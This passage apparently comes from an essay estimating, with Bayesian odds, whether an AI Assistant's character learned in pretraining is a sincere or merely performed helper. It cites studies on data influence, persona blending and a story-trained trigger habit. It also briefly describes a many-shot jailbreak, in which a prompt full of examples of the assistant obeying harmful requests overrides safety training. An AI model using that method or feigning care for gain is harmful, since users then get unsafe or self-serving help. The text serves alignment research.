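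Research on other kinds of learning also gives little support to simple proportionality. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million pretraining documents had influenced two models' answers. Code was strongly overrepresented among the most influential documents for mathematical questions. The answers to factual questions often appeared in one of the top documents, but the answers to mathematical questions almost never did. For those, the models seemed to draw a little on each of many documents that showed a similar procedure. A model might similarly learn how to treat people from many scenes of people being decent or selfish, but the study didn't test this.

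A model might learn nothing from very rare characters. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that what a model learns can change abruptly as the proportions of its training data change, and that the frequency needed for learning depends on the model's size. A small model could miss a type of helper that a larger one learns from the same corpus.

A more basic doubt is whether the model is choosing between characters at all. The story-trained Assistant kept saying that it was an AI and behaved normally until something triggered the new habit. Hardly anyone in web text starts talking about bees when told not to do something, so the model had no ready-made character to select. The researchers think it may instead be matching one situation to another that it represents similarly. They also found much weaker effects when they trained a base model on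 the stories mixed with data more like a pretraining corpus. If the model is matching situations, the prior of 0.51 is at most an average over many of them, and the Assistant could be sincere in some and not in others.

### Characters with mixed motives

The formula also counts each character as either sincere or not. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes post-training as shaping the Assistant from fragments of many speakers' personas, and warns that the result may be a patchwork with values nobody intended. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly see the Assistant as a particular configuration of traits formed in pretraining. They say it is still an open question how these traits combine.

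A prior of 0.51 could therefore mean that the model plays a sincere helper in about half of its conversations and a performed one in the rest. Or it could mean that the model always plays the same character, who cares about users about half as much as a devoted friend would. Researchers could tell these apart by gradually increasing what the model has to give up to help. In the first case, the advice would turn bad in some conversations as soon as there was anything to gain from it, but stay good much longer in others. In the second, it would turn bad at about the same point in nearly all of them, because the model would always be like the forum member who cares but won't give up his evening.

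If the model switches between two characters, developers can use post-training to reward the sincere one until it dominates. But if it has a single half-hearted character, there may be no better one to select, and developers would have to change that character's motives.

*Story Imprinting* gives some evidence that characters can blend. The researchers trained a model on stories about an ordinary helpful adviser and a second one who was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply in French. They prompted the Assistant to adopt these three features one at a time. As it adopted more of them, it also showed more of the second adviser's unrelated habits and fewer of the first's. Once it had two of the features, the second adviser's habits were more common than the first's.

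### How easily later training could change the prior

Odds are more useful than probabilities for comparing the prior with later training. A prior of 0.51 corresponds to odds of about 1.05:1. The odds in the table's best case (0.66) are 3.7 times those in its worst case (0.35), a difference of slightly less than two bits of evidence.

Post-training can easily supply more than that. A likelihood ratio of 6, the same as for the stranger who spent three evenings rescuing photographs, would raise a prior of 0.35 to 0.76, which is higher than the 0.66 a model would start with in the best case. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower 0.66 to 0.25.

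Another commenter on the essay by Marks and colleagues thinks that each fine-tuning document usually influences the model more than a pretraining document does, which would make the prior even easier to overturn. Even a prompt can overturn it. One way to get around an assistant's safety training is to fill the prompt with examples of it obeying harmful requests. Marks and colleagues explain that these examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this Assistant obeys everything.

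If post-training consists only of replies that both kinds of helper would write, it leaves the prior unchanged, but 0.51 is not very reassuring. The prior for a character who genuinely cares would be lower, at about 0.26 if half of the sincere helpers in each group would keep helping when it required a sacrifice.

Collecting more forum threads would improve these odds only slightly. Replacing the entire corpus with helper text would raise the prior to 0.70, which multiplies the odds of sincerity by only 2.2. A modest set of post-training examples in which a sincere helper would act differently from one pretending to care could do more.
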